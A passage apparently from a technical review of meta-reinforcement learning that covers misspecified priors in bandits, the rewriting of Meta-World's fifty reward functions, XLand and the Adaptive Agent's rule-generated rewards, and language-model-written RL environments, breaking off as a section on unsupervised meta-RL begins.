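Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough to have a known optimal solution. They trained ten networks per task on 20-step episodes. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

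They also compared the agents' internal states by fitting a map from one agent's states to the other's and checking whether the outputs still matched. The Bayes-optimal agent could reproduce the network's outputs closely, but the reverse worked less well. The researchers suspect that the networks store unnecessary detail, such as the order in which heads and tails came up when only the counts matter. For the bandits, this evidence is weaker than the behavioral match because even untrained networks often scored well on this comparison.

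Mikulik and colleagues attach the same two conditions as for prediction: an expressive enough network and training that converges. The RL² agent with 50 arms and 500 pulls had an expressive enough network, but its training did not converge. Training also took 100 million steps per bandit, each with a reward label, which is a lot for such small problems. Because the test tasks came from the training distribution, the tests are evidence only that the network absorbs whatever prior people give it.

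*VariBAD* (2019) makes the belief explicit. One part of the system learns to turn the history into a probability distribution over a short vector that describes the task. It is trained by predicting the task's states and rewards. The policy receives this distribution along with the current state. In a small grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD explored almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy, and from the third episode it matched an agent that knew the goal. An explicit belief lets us see how uncertain the agent is, but VariBAD uses the same rewards as RL² and also assumes someone has supplied a task distribution.

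### When the prior is wrong

The bandit with a safe arm shows what happens when the training tasks misrepresent the real ones. Suppose the unknown arm was good in most training tasks, with its rate drawn from Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner is greedy, meaning it pulls whichever arm has the higher estimate and ignores the value of information. It starts on the unknown arm and stays there when the estimates are tied.

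If the arm never gives a reward, the estimate after $k$ failures is $8/(10+k)$, which reaches 0.5 after six failures and falls below it after the seventh. With the uniform prior, the estimate drops to 1/3 after one failure, and the learner leaves immediately. A Bayes-optimal agent would leave no sooner than a greedy agent with the same prior, since it also counts the value of learning more.

With the Beta(8,2) prior, the greedy learner loses 3.5 units of reward on average compared with playing safe from the start, if the trial is long enough. The loss is the same for every true rate below 0.5, because the learner loses more per pull on a worse arm but abandons it sooner. With the uniform prior, the average loss is 0.5.

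The optimistic prior is better when it is right, though. If the arm's true average reward is 0.8, the learner with the uniform prior still has a 25% chance of giving it up, usually after an unlucky start. It never returns to that arm, because pulling the safe arm provides no new information about the other one. Over 100 pulls, that mistake loses nearly 30 units of reward. With Beta(8,2), the chance of giving up the good arm is about 1 in 16,000. Which prior is better depends on the real arms, so someone has to know roughly what they are like to choose one.

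The problem would be worse if the training distribution excluded bad arms. If every training arm had a success probability of at least 0.6, no number of failures could push a Bayesian learner's estimate below 0.6, and it would stay with the arm forever. A real network might behave differently, but the training objective gives no reason to expect sensible behavior, because such long runs of failures would almost never occur in training.

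Wang and colleagues showed how a wrong prior affects trained networks. They trained agents on pairs of arms whose payout rates always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence of a higher rate on the other. These agents did about as well as the Gittins index on new pairs of the same kind. On independent arms, they did worse than agents trained on independent arms because they relied on a link between the two rates that no longer existed.

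However, copying the real distribution is not always best. Agents trained on pairs with rates of 0.25 and 0.75 matched or slightly outperformed agents trained on the harder pairs of 0.4 and 0.6 when both were tested on the harder pairs. Agents trained on the harder pairs also transferred poorly to the other correlated pairs. A designer may therefore have to consider what the outer loop can learn from, as well as which tasks will come up.

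A wrong prior is also hard to notice from the agent's behavior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. Such an agent does not become more cautious or call for help when it meets an unfamiliar kind of task, unless it is meta-trained to, as the paper proposes.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on the damage for Thompson sampling. They measure the error in the prior by the total variation distance $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true prior and the wrong one assign to any event. If 99% of the real tasks follow the training distribution and 1% are of some other kind, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01. Over $H$ pulls, with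 average payouts that differ by at most $B$ between arms, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

compared with Thompson sampling with the right one. The square comes from two effects. The wrong prior changes each choice with a probability of at most about $2\varepsilon$, so the chance that the whole sequence of choices changes is at most $2H\varepsilon$. If it does change, the loss can be as much as $B$ on each of the $H$ pulls.

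For 10 pulls, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound on the loss is 2 units out of a possible 10. For 100 pulls it is 200, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, so a better analysis could only improve the constant. The two priors in the safe-arm example are about 0.54 apart, which is too far for the bound to help even over 10 pulls.

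The theorem covers rules whose choices change gradually as beliefs change. It does not cover the greedy learner, whose choice reverses when its estimate moves from 0.501 to 0.499. A Bayes-optimal policy can switch just as abruptly, so the theorem does not directly apply to a fully trained RL² agent either.

For that agent, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, switching from the training distribution to the real one changes the average return of any fixed policy by at most $H\varepsilon$. The agent's policy is the best one on the training distribution. The switch can lower its return by at most $H\varepsilon$ and raise the return of the best policy for the real distribution by at most $H\varepsilon$, so the agent falls short of that policy by at most $2H\varepsilon$, or 2 units over 100 pulls when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

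So if whoever specifies the tasks forgets a rare kind, the agent's average performance drops only slightly. But the agent may fail completely on the forgotten tasks, and these could be the dangerous ones, such as the one kitchen in a hundred where the robot cook encounters a gas leak. The argument also assumes perfect training, and the results with 50 arms show how far a real agent can be from that.

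It may be possible to estimate the prior from earlier tasks instead of guessing it. Simchowitz and colleagues did this in a simulated bandit with six arms and ten pulls per task, and Thompson sampling with the estimated prior soon did better than with a fixed wrong one. One of their motivating examples is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. Earlier visitors are samples from the right distribution, and if clicks serve as the reward, no one has to label anything. Someone still has to choose clicks as the goal, but only once for all visitors. The approach is harder to use for robots, because early mistakes do more harm and a robot in a kitchen has no ready-made reward signal like clicks.

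### Memory-based agents in 2026

Agents with memory have become much larger since 2016. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, trained on a vast number of tasks, with rewards that a program generated from a set of rules. Much of the other work has focused on the memory. The original RL² has to compress a whole trial into its hidden state, a single vector of fixed size. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can use information from every earlier step directly, but their computation grows with the square of the trial's length.

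*METTA* tries to avoid both problems. Its memory within an episode is a small model that takes a gradient step at every time step, learning to predict one transformed version of the input from another. This requires no extra labels, and the computation grows only linearly with the episode's length. The agent stores a summary at the end of each episode and retrieves the relevant ones in later episodes.

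The agent succeeded on over 50% of attempts at held-out kinds of task in Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. New kinds of task are a harder test than new goals for familiar tasks, and METTA's advantage over earlier methods, including RL², MAML and VariBAD, was especially large on them. The agent still failed on a large share of attempts, even though its input included the goal's coordinates. The comparison used default settings for the other methods and a small training budget, so more tuning or longer training might narrow the gap.

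METTA also did better than transformer-based agents in mazes where the only reward comes at the goal. A longer memory helps there because the agent gets no reward while it searches and has to remember where it has already looked. Learning from a reward given only at the goal could reduce the feedback a new task requires, since a person would only have to confirm success.

The network still takes the same four inputs as in RL²: the state, the last action, the last reward and the end-of-episode flag. Better memory lets an agent learn more from each reward, but it doesn't provide the rewards for training. In Meta-World, people had to write those separately for each kind of task.

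## Meta-World: fifty hand-written reward functions

In the cases so far, a single formula or sampling rule covered all the training tasks. That is impossible in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm is given 50 kinds of tabletop task, such as opening a door, pulling a lever, hammering, and dropping a basketball into a basket. Each kind has its own hand-written dense reward.

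They wanted a harder test than a cheetah running at different speeds, one that could show whether meta-RL helps with entirely new behavior.

### Variation in position and variation in kind

Yu and colleagues distinguish parametric variation, where positions change within one kind of task, from non-parametric variation, where the kind of task changes. A new position needs no new reward function, but a new kind of task usually needs one.

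Meta-World varies both the kind of task and the positions of objects and goals within each kind. The positions change because an agent that always found the door in one place and the drawer in another could memorize where each object is. This variation also makes different kinds of task overlap, since closing a drawer from some starting positions is almost the same as pushing a block.

The benchmark has three tests for meta-RL:

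- ML1 uses one kind of task. The agent trains on 50 combinations of object and goal positions and then faces 50 new ones. It cannot see the goal and has to find it by trial and error.
- ML10 trains on ten kinds of task and tests on five others.
- ML45 trains on 45 kinds and tests on the remaining five.

ML1 needs one hand-written reward function, as the cheetah experiments did. ML10 needs 15 and ML45 needs all 50. These counts include the held-out tasks because the agent also receives rewards while it adapts to them. Yu and colleagues chose training tasks to resemble the held-out ones. A team that cannot foresee its robot's tasks would probably choose training tasks that resemble them less closely.

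Each kind of task also has a one-line success test, which usually checks whether the object is within a few centimeters of its target. This test defines what people want from the arm. The dense reward is longer because most of it is needed to guide an untrained agent to that result.

### The first rewards and their faults

The developers did not write the first 50 rewards from scratch. According to McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, they wrote one for picking up an object and placing it at a goal, and then altered it for every other task. Their appendix adds that the original was for a version of the task with a wall in the way. It rewarded the arm for going through six steps:

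1. Move the open gripper above the object.
2. Lower the gripper.
3. Close it once it is near enough, and keep a record that this has happened.
4. Lift the object high enough to clear any walls.
5. Carry it to a point above the goal.
6. Lower it to the goal.

For other tasks the developers deleted the steps that did not apply. For example, the reward for reaching a point kept only the part about approaching a position. This saved work and produced adequate rewards for some tasks, but in others an agent could optimize the reward and still never achieve a high success rate.

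Another problem is that the record in step 3 can make two identical situations earn different rewards, depending on what happened earlier. In an MDP, the reward depends only on the current state and action.

Users then reported on the project's GitHub page that the rewards had problems, and the developers rewrote many of the functions, according to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021).

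The new rewards were designed with four aims. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, should reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. The rewards should not require unnecessary movements, such as lifting an object as if over a wall when there is no wall. They should have similar scales across tasks and depend only on the current situation.

When PPO did poorly on a task, the developers could add conditions to that task's reward until training worked. In the end, PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Checking every reward once by training PPO takes a billion simulated steps of computing, and a person still has to review 50 sets of results and decide what to change.

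Some of the reward design choices depended more on the learning algorithm than on the task. The developers found that PPO learned significantly better when the maximum reward per step was 10 instead of 1, although multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which behavior is best.

### One reward, term by term

The new pick-and-place reward shows what a person had to specify. In slightly simplified notation, it is

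$$R=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if } d\le 5\text{ cm}\\ G\,(1+5L)+C\otimes L & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the object to its target. The other terms are:

- $L$ is a progress score. It approaches 1 as the object gets within 5 cm of the target and falls toward 0 farther away.
- $C$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the fingers surround and grip the object.
- $G$ is 1 if the arm has grasped the object and lifted it off the table, and 0 otherwise. Three thresholds decide this.
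- $\otimes$ is the Hamacher product, $a\otimes b=ab/(a+b-ab)$. It works as a soft "and", since it is high only when both scores are high.

If the fingers are around the object but have not gripped it ($C=0.5$), and the progress score $L$ is 0.2, the reward is about 0.17. If the arm then grips the object fully and lifts it, $C$ and $G$ become 1 and the reward jumps to 2.2. Carrying the object until $L$ is 0.5 raises the reward to 4. The reward is nearly 7 just outside the 5 cm limit and 10 inside it.

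Each part rewards the arm for taking the next step. Without the term for the grip, an agent that had never lifted the object would get little reward for closing its fingers. But somebody had to choose about ten constants, including three that define a good grip, and check that no combination of them rewarded something useless.

Simpler tasks have simpler reward functions. The reward for reaching a point, for example, is just ten times a progress score for the gripper. Some tasks also share a formula, as opening and closing a window do, and pushing and pulling a coffee mug. The appendix to the benchmark paper contains about 40 distinct formulas for the 50 tasks.

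### What the rewriting changed

The pick-and-place reward peaked at around 1,200 per step in the old version and at 10 in the new one. The new rewards replaced the old ones under the same benchmark name, a largely undocumented change, so researchers kept comparing results from different rewards.

McLean and colleagues measured the effect by running the same algorithms on both versions. They started with multi-task training, where the agent learns a fixed set of tasks with none held out, can see the goal, and receives a label for the current task. The table shows success rates for three neural-network designs that share parameters between tasks. The "published" column comes from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

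| Method | Ten tasks, published | Ten tasks, old rewards | Ten tasks, new rewards | Fifty tasks, old rewards | Fifty tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

On ten tasks, PaCo gained 47 percentage points from the new rewards. The largest gap between any two methods on those rewards is about 11 points, so the reward version mattered more than the choice of network.

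In the published comparison, soft modularization trails MOORE by 17 points, but its figure came from the old rewards and MOORE's from the new ones. When both use the new rewards, soft modularization is slightly ahead. Readers of the published figures could easily have attributed the gap to a better network, when it was partly due to an easier reward.

McLean and colleagues think reward scale explains much of the improvement. The multi-task methods train a network to predict future rewards, and tasks with large rewards can dominate this training. For example, if rewards reach 1,200 in one task and 10 in another, the same percentage error produces a squared error 14,400 times as large on the first task. With the new rewards, predictions improved along with success rates.

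The rewriting affected meta-RL differently. McLean and colleagues ran MAML and RL² with both the old and new rewards, using ten random seeds, and plotted success on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45. They found no statistical difference between MAML with either set of rewards and RL² with the new ones. RL² with the old rewards succeeded much less often, which matched the weak result in the original benchmark paper.

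They suggest that MAML was barely affected because its implementation fits a new estimate of expected returns to every batch, which keeps the updates from becoming too large. RL² uses the same kind of estimate, but it also receives the raw reward as an input, and rewards that range up to 1,200 make the network hard to train. The bandit agent that read the best arm's number from a payout also depended on the scale of its rewards.

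Testing the old rewards only with MAML would not have revealed this problem. A reward that works for one learner may not work for another, which makes 50 of them harder to maintain.

### Success on the held-out tasks

Yu and colleagues revised their paper in 2021 with results for the new rewards. They tested MAML, RL² and PEARL. PEARL infers a short description of the task from experience and gives it to the policy. The table shows the highest success rates reached in training, averaged over tasks and ten runs, so the figures are favorable.

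| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

Other groups have had trouble reproducing these results. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues got about 10% with RL² on the held-out tasks of ML45, also with the new rewards, though they had not tuned their settings. That is 23 points below Yu and colleagues' result for the same algorithm, a much larger gap than the one between MAML and RL² on either benchmark.

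*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports worse results for MAML on ML10, with 21.0% success on the training tasks and 13.2% on the held-out ones. Among the held-out tasks, MAML closed a door in 42% of attempts and swept a puck into a hole in 20%, but it opened a drawer in only 4% and never placed an object on a shelf or pulled a lever. The training tasks included opening a door and sweeping a puck, so nearly all the held-out success came from two tasks that closely resembled training tasks.

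More recent methods do better. On the held-out tasks, *METTA* led earlier methods by up to about 40 points. But its success rate of over 50% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table, because its agent could see the goal's coordinates. The original benchmark hides these in ML1, and McLean and colleagues hide them in all the meta-RL tests.

In an additional experiment, switching off the memory updates within each episode made little difference on ML10 but greatly reduced success in mazes where the agent had to find the goal. This suggests that, with the goal visible, adapting to a Meta-World task mainly means recognizing what kind of task it is.

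*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) improves the agent's belief about the task instead of its memory. VariBAD has to approximate this belief. The agent in this paper learns a set of features and assumes that rewards and next states depend linearly on them, so it can update the belief exactly. You and Kurniawati report the best average test performance on Meta-World among nine methods, including RL², MAML and VariBAD.

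Even 2026 methods do not always succeed. One configuration of Grigsby and colleagues' agent had a success rate near zero on the five held-out tasks of ML45 at every level of exploration noise they tested.

The imitation-learning method in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reached 56.80% on the new tasks of ML10 and 37.53% on those of ML45 after brief fine-tuning. Because it learns from demonstrations, its scores are weak evidence about the value of the 45 reward functions. They do suggest that the held-out tasks are still difficult with demonstrations, which often give an agent richer guidance than rewards do.

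### A weak learner or the wrong tasks

Low success on held-out tasks may mean that the learner is weak, or that the training tasks are too few or too different from the held-out ones. Writing more reward functions can help only if the training tasks are the problem.

Performance on the training tasks helps distinguish these explanations. PPO learned nearly all 50 tasks when trained on them one at a time, so most of the new rewards are good enough to learn from. MAML reached only 40.7% on the 45 tasks it trained on, which is a failure of the learner. On ML10, RL² mastered most of its training tasks but still failed on most new ones. This is the pattern to expect from too few kinds of task, but a learner that memorizes instead of generalizing would also produce it.

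A shortage of training tasks may not be the whole explanation, because going from ten kinds to 45 did not clearly help. RL² scored slightly lower on the held-out tasks of ML45 than on those of ML10, but the two benchmarks hold out different tasks, and RL² also learned its training tasks less well on ML45. McLean and colleagues added an intermediate set with 25 training tasks and found that MAML performed about equally well whatever the size of the set, so dozens of additional reward functions made no visible difference to it.

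A learner that cannot master its training tasks is unlikely to benefit from more of them, so this doesn't show that more tasks are useless. METTA outperformed RL² and MAML by a wide margin under the same test conditions and with the same reward functions, so much of their shortfall must have come from the learners.

The 2025 results for MAML suggest that the answer also varies by task. None of the ten training tasks closely resembles pulling a lever, so adding one that does might help. Placing an object on a shelf does resemble some training tasks, such as inserting a peg and putting a ball in a basket, but MAML succeeded in only 5% of attempts at each of those. For the shelf task, a better learner seems more urgent than another reward function.

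### What the 45 rewards bought

The main benefit of the 45 training rewards was faster learning. In McLean and colleagues' tests, an agent adapts to a held-out task over ten episodes. At 500 steps per episode, the length Yu and colleagues used, that is 5,000 steps, while PPO was given 20 million for each task, or 4,000 times as many. The agent is also much less reliable than PPO. With the better methods, it succeeds in perhaps a third to a half of attempts, while PPO reaches roughly 90% on most tasks.

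The training rewards did not reduce the work of specifying the five new tasks. Each still had its own hand-written dense reward, which the agent used to adapt. Meta-RL therefore needed 50 hand-written reward functions, while ordinary RL would have needed only five for the same five tasks.

If an agent trained on 45 dense rewards could learn later tasks from their one-line success tests alone, those tasks could take less work to specify. Yu and colleagues noted that the tests could serve as sparse rewards but left this to future work. The standard ML10 and ML45 scores therefore measure how much experience an agent saves on a new task when someone has already written its full reward.

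## XLand and the Adaptive Agent: rewards generated from a set of rules

In Meta-World, each new kind of task usually needed a new hand-written reward. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D playground, uses the same reward rule for every task. The agent earns 1 at each moment when its goal is met and 0 otherwise. A program assembles the goals from a small vocabulary, so it can produce billions of tasks without anyone writing another reward.

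Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues introduced XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Bauer, Baumli and colleagues extended it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) and used it to train the Adaptive Agent (AdA), a meta-RL agent whose largest version has more than 500 million parameters.

### One reward rule for every goal

A goal in XLand consists of predicates, which are statements about the simulated world that are either true or false at a given moment. One example is "near(purple sphere, yellow pyramid)". In the first version of XLand, goals could join several predicates with "and" and "or". If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when the $j$-th predicate of the $i$-th alternative is true in state $s$, and 0 when it is false, the reward for a goal $g$ is

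$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum works as "and", because a single false predicate makes it 0, and the maximum works as "or", because one fully satisfied alternative makes it 1. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). Stooke and colleagues calculated that about 200 predicates, combined into three alternatives of three predicates each, give more than $10^{18}$ different goals.

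This resembles the success tests in Meta-World, but AdA trains on the test alone, without a dense reward. Bauer and colleagues also dropped the shaping rewards that earlier work had used in the first rounds of training.

They also simplified the goals to a single predicate or its negation, and made the worlds more complicated instead. Their main addition was the production rule, which has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed objects appear.

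### One task from its parts

The generator builds a task for one player roughly as follows. The objects and rules here are made up for illustration.

1. It draws a goal, such as hold(player, black cube).
2. It adds a chain of one to four production rules that leads to the goal. Here there is one: if a yellow sphere is near a purple pyramid, both disappear and a black cube appears.
3. It places the sphere and the pyramid in the world, along with up to ten distracting objects, including a purple cube.
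4. It adds dead ends. If the yellow sphere touches the purple cube, both disappear and a new purple cube appears. The agent has now lost its sphere and cannot make the black cube until the next attempt.
5. It hides some or all of the rules from the agent.

The program then combines this game with a landscape of floors and ramps, which another generator has put together from tiles.

Suppose an attempt lasts 20 seconds and the simulator runs at 30 frames per second. An agent that experiments for 12 seconds before picking up the black cube earns a reward on each of the remaining 240 frames. If it remembers the right pair and needs only 5 seconds on its next attempt, it earns a reward on 450 frames. Faster solutions therefore earn more, even though the reward has no explicit term for speed. But the agent earns nothing for partial progress, so carrying the sphere toward the pyramid earns the same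 as standing still.

### About a thousand goals

The tasks are described using four shapes, three colors, four relations (touching, near, hold and see) and the word "not". Bauer and colleagues estimate that this vocabulary yields at least $10^{40}$ tasks, assuming seven predicates, up to five production rules and up to 20 objects. The table shows roughly where this number comes from. It counts a predicate with its two objects swapped as a different predicate.

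| Part of the task | Calculation | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7 predicates × 12 kinds of object × 12 | About 1,000 |
| One production rule | About 1,000 conditions × 455 sets of up to three new objects | About 460,000 |
| Five production rules | Any five of the 460,000 | More than $10^{26}$ |

The choice of starting objects and of what to hide accounts for most of the rest.

Almost all of the variety is therefore in how the world works. The $10^{40}$ tasks share only about a thousand reward functions, far fewer than the $10^{18}$ of the first XLand. The same goal can still require very different behavior. To hold a black cube, for example, the agent may only have to pick one up, or it may have to make one by working through a chain of four rules. Similarly, the robot cook would have a practically unlimited supply of kitchens and recipes but only about a thousand dishes to make.

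### Training on sparse rewards

AdA uses its memory to learn, as RL² does. At each step it receives an image, its last action and reward, an encoding of the goal, and any production rules that are not hidden. Because the goal is given, AdA only has to discover how to achieve it. During training it gets one to six attempts at a task, each 10 to 40 seconds long.

The agent's memory is a transformer. When Bauer and colleagues replaced it with a plain recurrent network of the same total size, the agent failed to adapt. The RL algorithm also trains the network to predict rewards and its own actions a few steps ahead. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* presents the agent as a version of VariBAD with a transformer, but Bauer and colleagues describe it as a model-based form of RL², and the losses they list do not train an explicit belief about the task.

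Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, and some goals already hold at the start. Nobody could check billions of tasks by hand, so the researchers compared two automatic filters:

- No-op filtering lets the agent and a policy that does nothing each make ten attempts at a new task. The task enters training only if doing nothing scores poorly, the agent does not already succeed too often, and the agent's scores vary and differ from those of doing nothing.
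- Prioritized level replay keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of future reward were furthest off in its last attempt. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn there. It trains only on tasks from this archive, while the program keeps testing new ones for admission.

Both filters did much better than drawing tasks at random. Prioritized level replay did best, especially when the agent had many attempts.

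The last part of AdA's training method is distillation from a smaller network, which is trained first. For its first four billion steps, AdA also learns to match this teacher's action probabilities. A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million without a teacher, but clearly better with one. Distillation also helped when the student and teacher were the same size and the comparison included the teacher's experience.

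Training the single-player agent took five weeks on 64 Google TPU chips, and the agent was still improving at the end. AdA's part of this training was 100 billion steps, more than 400 years of play at the agent's normal speed. XLand thus replaces much of the work of shaping rewards with computation.

### How well it adapts

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks with games and landscapes it had not seen. Its score improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. The score kept improving up to 13 attempts, although the agent had never had more than six in training. A version trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory could adapt for more than half an hour.

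AdA did not explore more when it was told it had more attempts. Its average score on the first attempt was practically the same whether it had one attempt or eight. Bauer and colleagues note that giving up early reward to learn more may never pay off in their tasks. They add that training may also have discouraged this, because rewards in early attempts counted too.

To compare AdA with people, the team designed 30 single-player tasks by hand and tested 100 human players on them, after the players had practiced on 23 other tasks. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players' over the first few attempts. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the players reported lag. The researchers also used scores on these 30 tasks to choose the best agent's training settings, which may have helped AdA somewhat. AdA adapts to new tasks on a human timescale, but only after training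 for the equivalent of 400 years.

AdA's failures are consistent with a learned prior over tasks. In one task, touching or lifting either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third object. People solved this but AdA did not, even after watching a person do it. Situations that require using an object as a tool this way are extremely rare in XLand. In two tasks with the same layout, AdA did better when the goal was a black cube on the left than when it was a yellow cube on the right, apparently because of a bias from training.

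### Which number of tasks matters

Bauer and colleagues compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher when trained on the larger pool, particularly on the tasks that were hardest for them, and the larger of two networks benefited more.

It may seem odd that the small pool of 200 million tasks had too few, since the agent could not have practiced them all. In this experiment it trained for 25 billion steps. Each task that passed the filter ran 30 times, with at least 75 steps per run, so the agent can have practiced at most about 11 million tasks.

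The probable explanation is that the pools reuse their parts. The small one combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the large one combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Eleven million tasks would use each world about 2,800 times in the small pool and 220 times in the large one. An agent can memorize a world it has seen thousands of times, even if the game is always new. So the number of distinct worlds and games is probably more informative than the number of tasks they can form.

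Variety among the worlds mattered too. When the researchers replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room and 5,000 arrangements of objects, performance began to fall once the transformer had more than 42 million parameters. With varied worlds, performance kept rising up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison. The two groups of agents had different teachers, which could explain part of the difference.

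### What people still had to do

People wrote the simulator, the vocabulary and the program that samples tasks. The vocabulary needed a few definitions, such as "near" meaning within one meter. The sampler took more judgment, because the researchers had to decide how long the chains should be and how many distractors to add. They also included dead ends so that the agent would not simply trigger every rule it could. These decisions shape the prior as much as the choice of payout rates did for the bandits.

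The filters reduced the work of checking tasks but took some work to configure. No-op filtering has seven thresholds, and the team tried 18 combinations of settings for prioritized level replay. The filters test whether the agent has something to learn from a task, but they cannot be used to determine whether anyone would want the task done. This does not matter for XLand tasks involving purple pyramids, but it would matter for tasks in a kitchen.

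Although XLand is highly automated, the team still had to write 58 test tasks by hand to find out what the agent could do, because the generated test tasks are often hard for people to understand. Thirty of the handwritten tasks are for one player and 28 are for two. The paper credits six of its 25 contributors with writing tasks.

Specifying a new task takes very little work once all this exists. A user picks a goal from the vocabulary, and the simulator computes the reward. Ordinary RL could use the same reward, but a pretrained agent learns better from a reward this sparse. Stooke and colleagues found that training from scratch on a new XLand task often failed completely, while their pretrained agent improved greatly after 100 million further steps, about 30 minutes of computing. Someone might have had to write a dense reward to make ordinary RL work on those tasks.

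That agent did not receive rewards as an input, and it improved by changing its weights, so the result supports broad pretraining more than meta-RL specifically. AdA later adapted to new tasks within minutes without changing its weights, with only sparse rewards in both the training tasks and the new ones.

### Wishes the predicates cannot express

XLand's reward depends only on the current state, so a goal cannot refer to the past. It cannot express "put the pan back where you found it" or "never let the milk boil over". Production rules can get around this in some cases. In one of the hand-made tasks, the player has to push objects without lifting them. The goal could not include that condition, so the designers added rules that destroy any object the player lifts. The maker of a real robot cannot change the laws of the world in this way.

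The goals are also binary. Two objects are either near each other or not, so a user cannot ask for them to be as close as possible, or for the agent to handle them gently. A goal cannot express that tea would be best but coffee is acceptable, since every satisfied goal gives a reward of 1. AdA's simplified goals cannot even combine two conditions directly.

Other goals would need new predicates. "Hot(soup)" would be easy to add to a simulator that models temperature, and "hot" would be useful in many goals. "Tasty(soup)" would need a test that nobody knows how to program. Even "near" is harder to check in a real kitchen, because a simulator stores every object's position, while a robot has to work it out from its cameras. Rule-generated rewards therefore take little work to specify when people can reduce what they want to a few checkable facts.

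### Two open successors

Few research groups can afford AdA's training. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source version of XLand's idea for simple grid worlds, with ready-made collections of millions of tasks. Its baseline agents train at millions of steps per second, so 100 billion steps would take about a day or less, though in a much simpler world than AdA's.

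*XLand-100B* (2024) attributes the narrow task distributions of earlier meta-RL research to the time and money needed to train on many different tasks. XLand-MiniGrid keeps the sparse rewards and takes its rules and goals from XLand, so neither its developers nor the people who use their benchmarks have to invent a task language. The work of designing a reward language can therefore benefit many projects.

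*Kinetix* (2024) uses one fixed reward rule for all its tasks, which are physics-based control problems. There is no choice of goals, so all the variety has to come from the scenes. This leaves people even less to write during training than in XLand. But a user who wants a particular result has to build a scene in which following the fixed rule produces it, much as the XLand designers did when they made lifting destructive.

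### Environments written by language models

Language models can now also write environments, which could reduce the work that XLand left to people. How much work this saves depends on how people check the environments.

Simulation typically takes 50–90% of the running time in RL training. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) uses coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to translate existing environments into much faster code, including a Game Boy emulator and the battle simulator Pokémon Showdown. An agent receives the original code and a set of instructions, then revises its translation until the translation passes verification.

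The paper stresses that generating code is not enough for RL environments. A small error in the rules would not necessarily crash the program, and an agent could train for days on a game with the wrong rules. Translating an existing game makes such errors easier to find, because the original shows the correct result for any sequence of actions. But relying on an existing game also means that translation saves no reward design. People had already decided what counts as winning at Pokémon, and the translation only has to preserve that decision.

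*Octax* (2025) addresses the harder problem of writing new games. It provides a fast simulator for CHIP-8, a simple platform for arcade games from the 1970s, and a seven-step procedure in which a language model writes complete games from short descriptions. To evaluate generated games, the researchers trained PPO at three levels of difficulty. PPO reached a return of 10 on the first level within a million steps, 9 on the second and 8 on the third, where it learned most slowly. The researchers conclude that the language model can produce games with a meaningful range of difficulty.

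These learning curves are useful evidence that the games run and that an agent can score in them, but weak evidence that the games match their descriptions. If a bug let the player score by standing in a corner, PPO might find it and produce an equally good curve. A new game has no original to compare it with, so a person would still have to read the code or watch the trained agent play. In XLand, a careful check of four relations covers every goal the generator can produce. When a language model writes a separate scoring rule for each game, each rule needs its own check, as in Meta-World.

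## Unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning: training tasks without human rewards

XLand's designers wrote a small vocabulary of goals, and a program combined them into tasks. In 2018, Gupta and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need even this vocabulary. Their agent first explores an environment that has no rewards. A program then turns the behaviors the agent finds into reward functions for meta-training, so no one writes a reward until a user has a new task for the agent.

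This would remove the largest source of human work in Meta-World, where people wrote a reward for nearly every kind of training task. It would also mean nobody checks whether the agent is practicing anything useful.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

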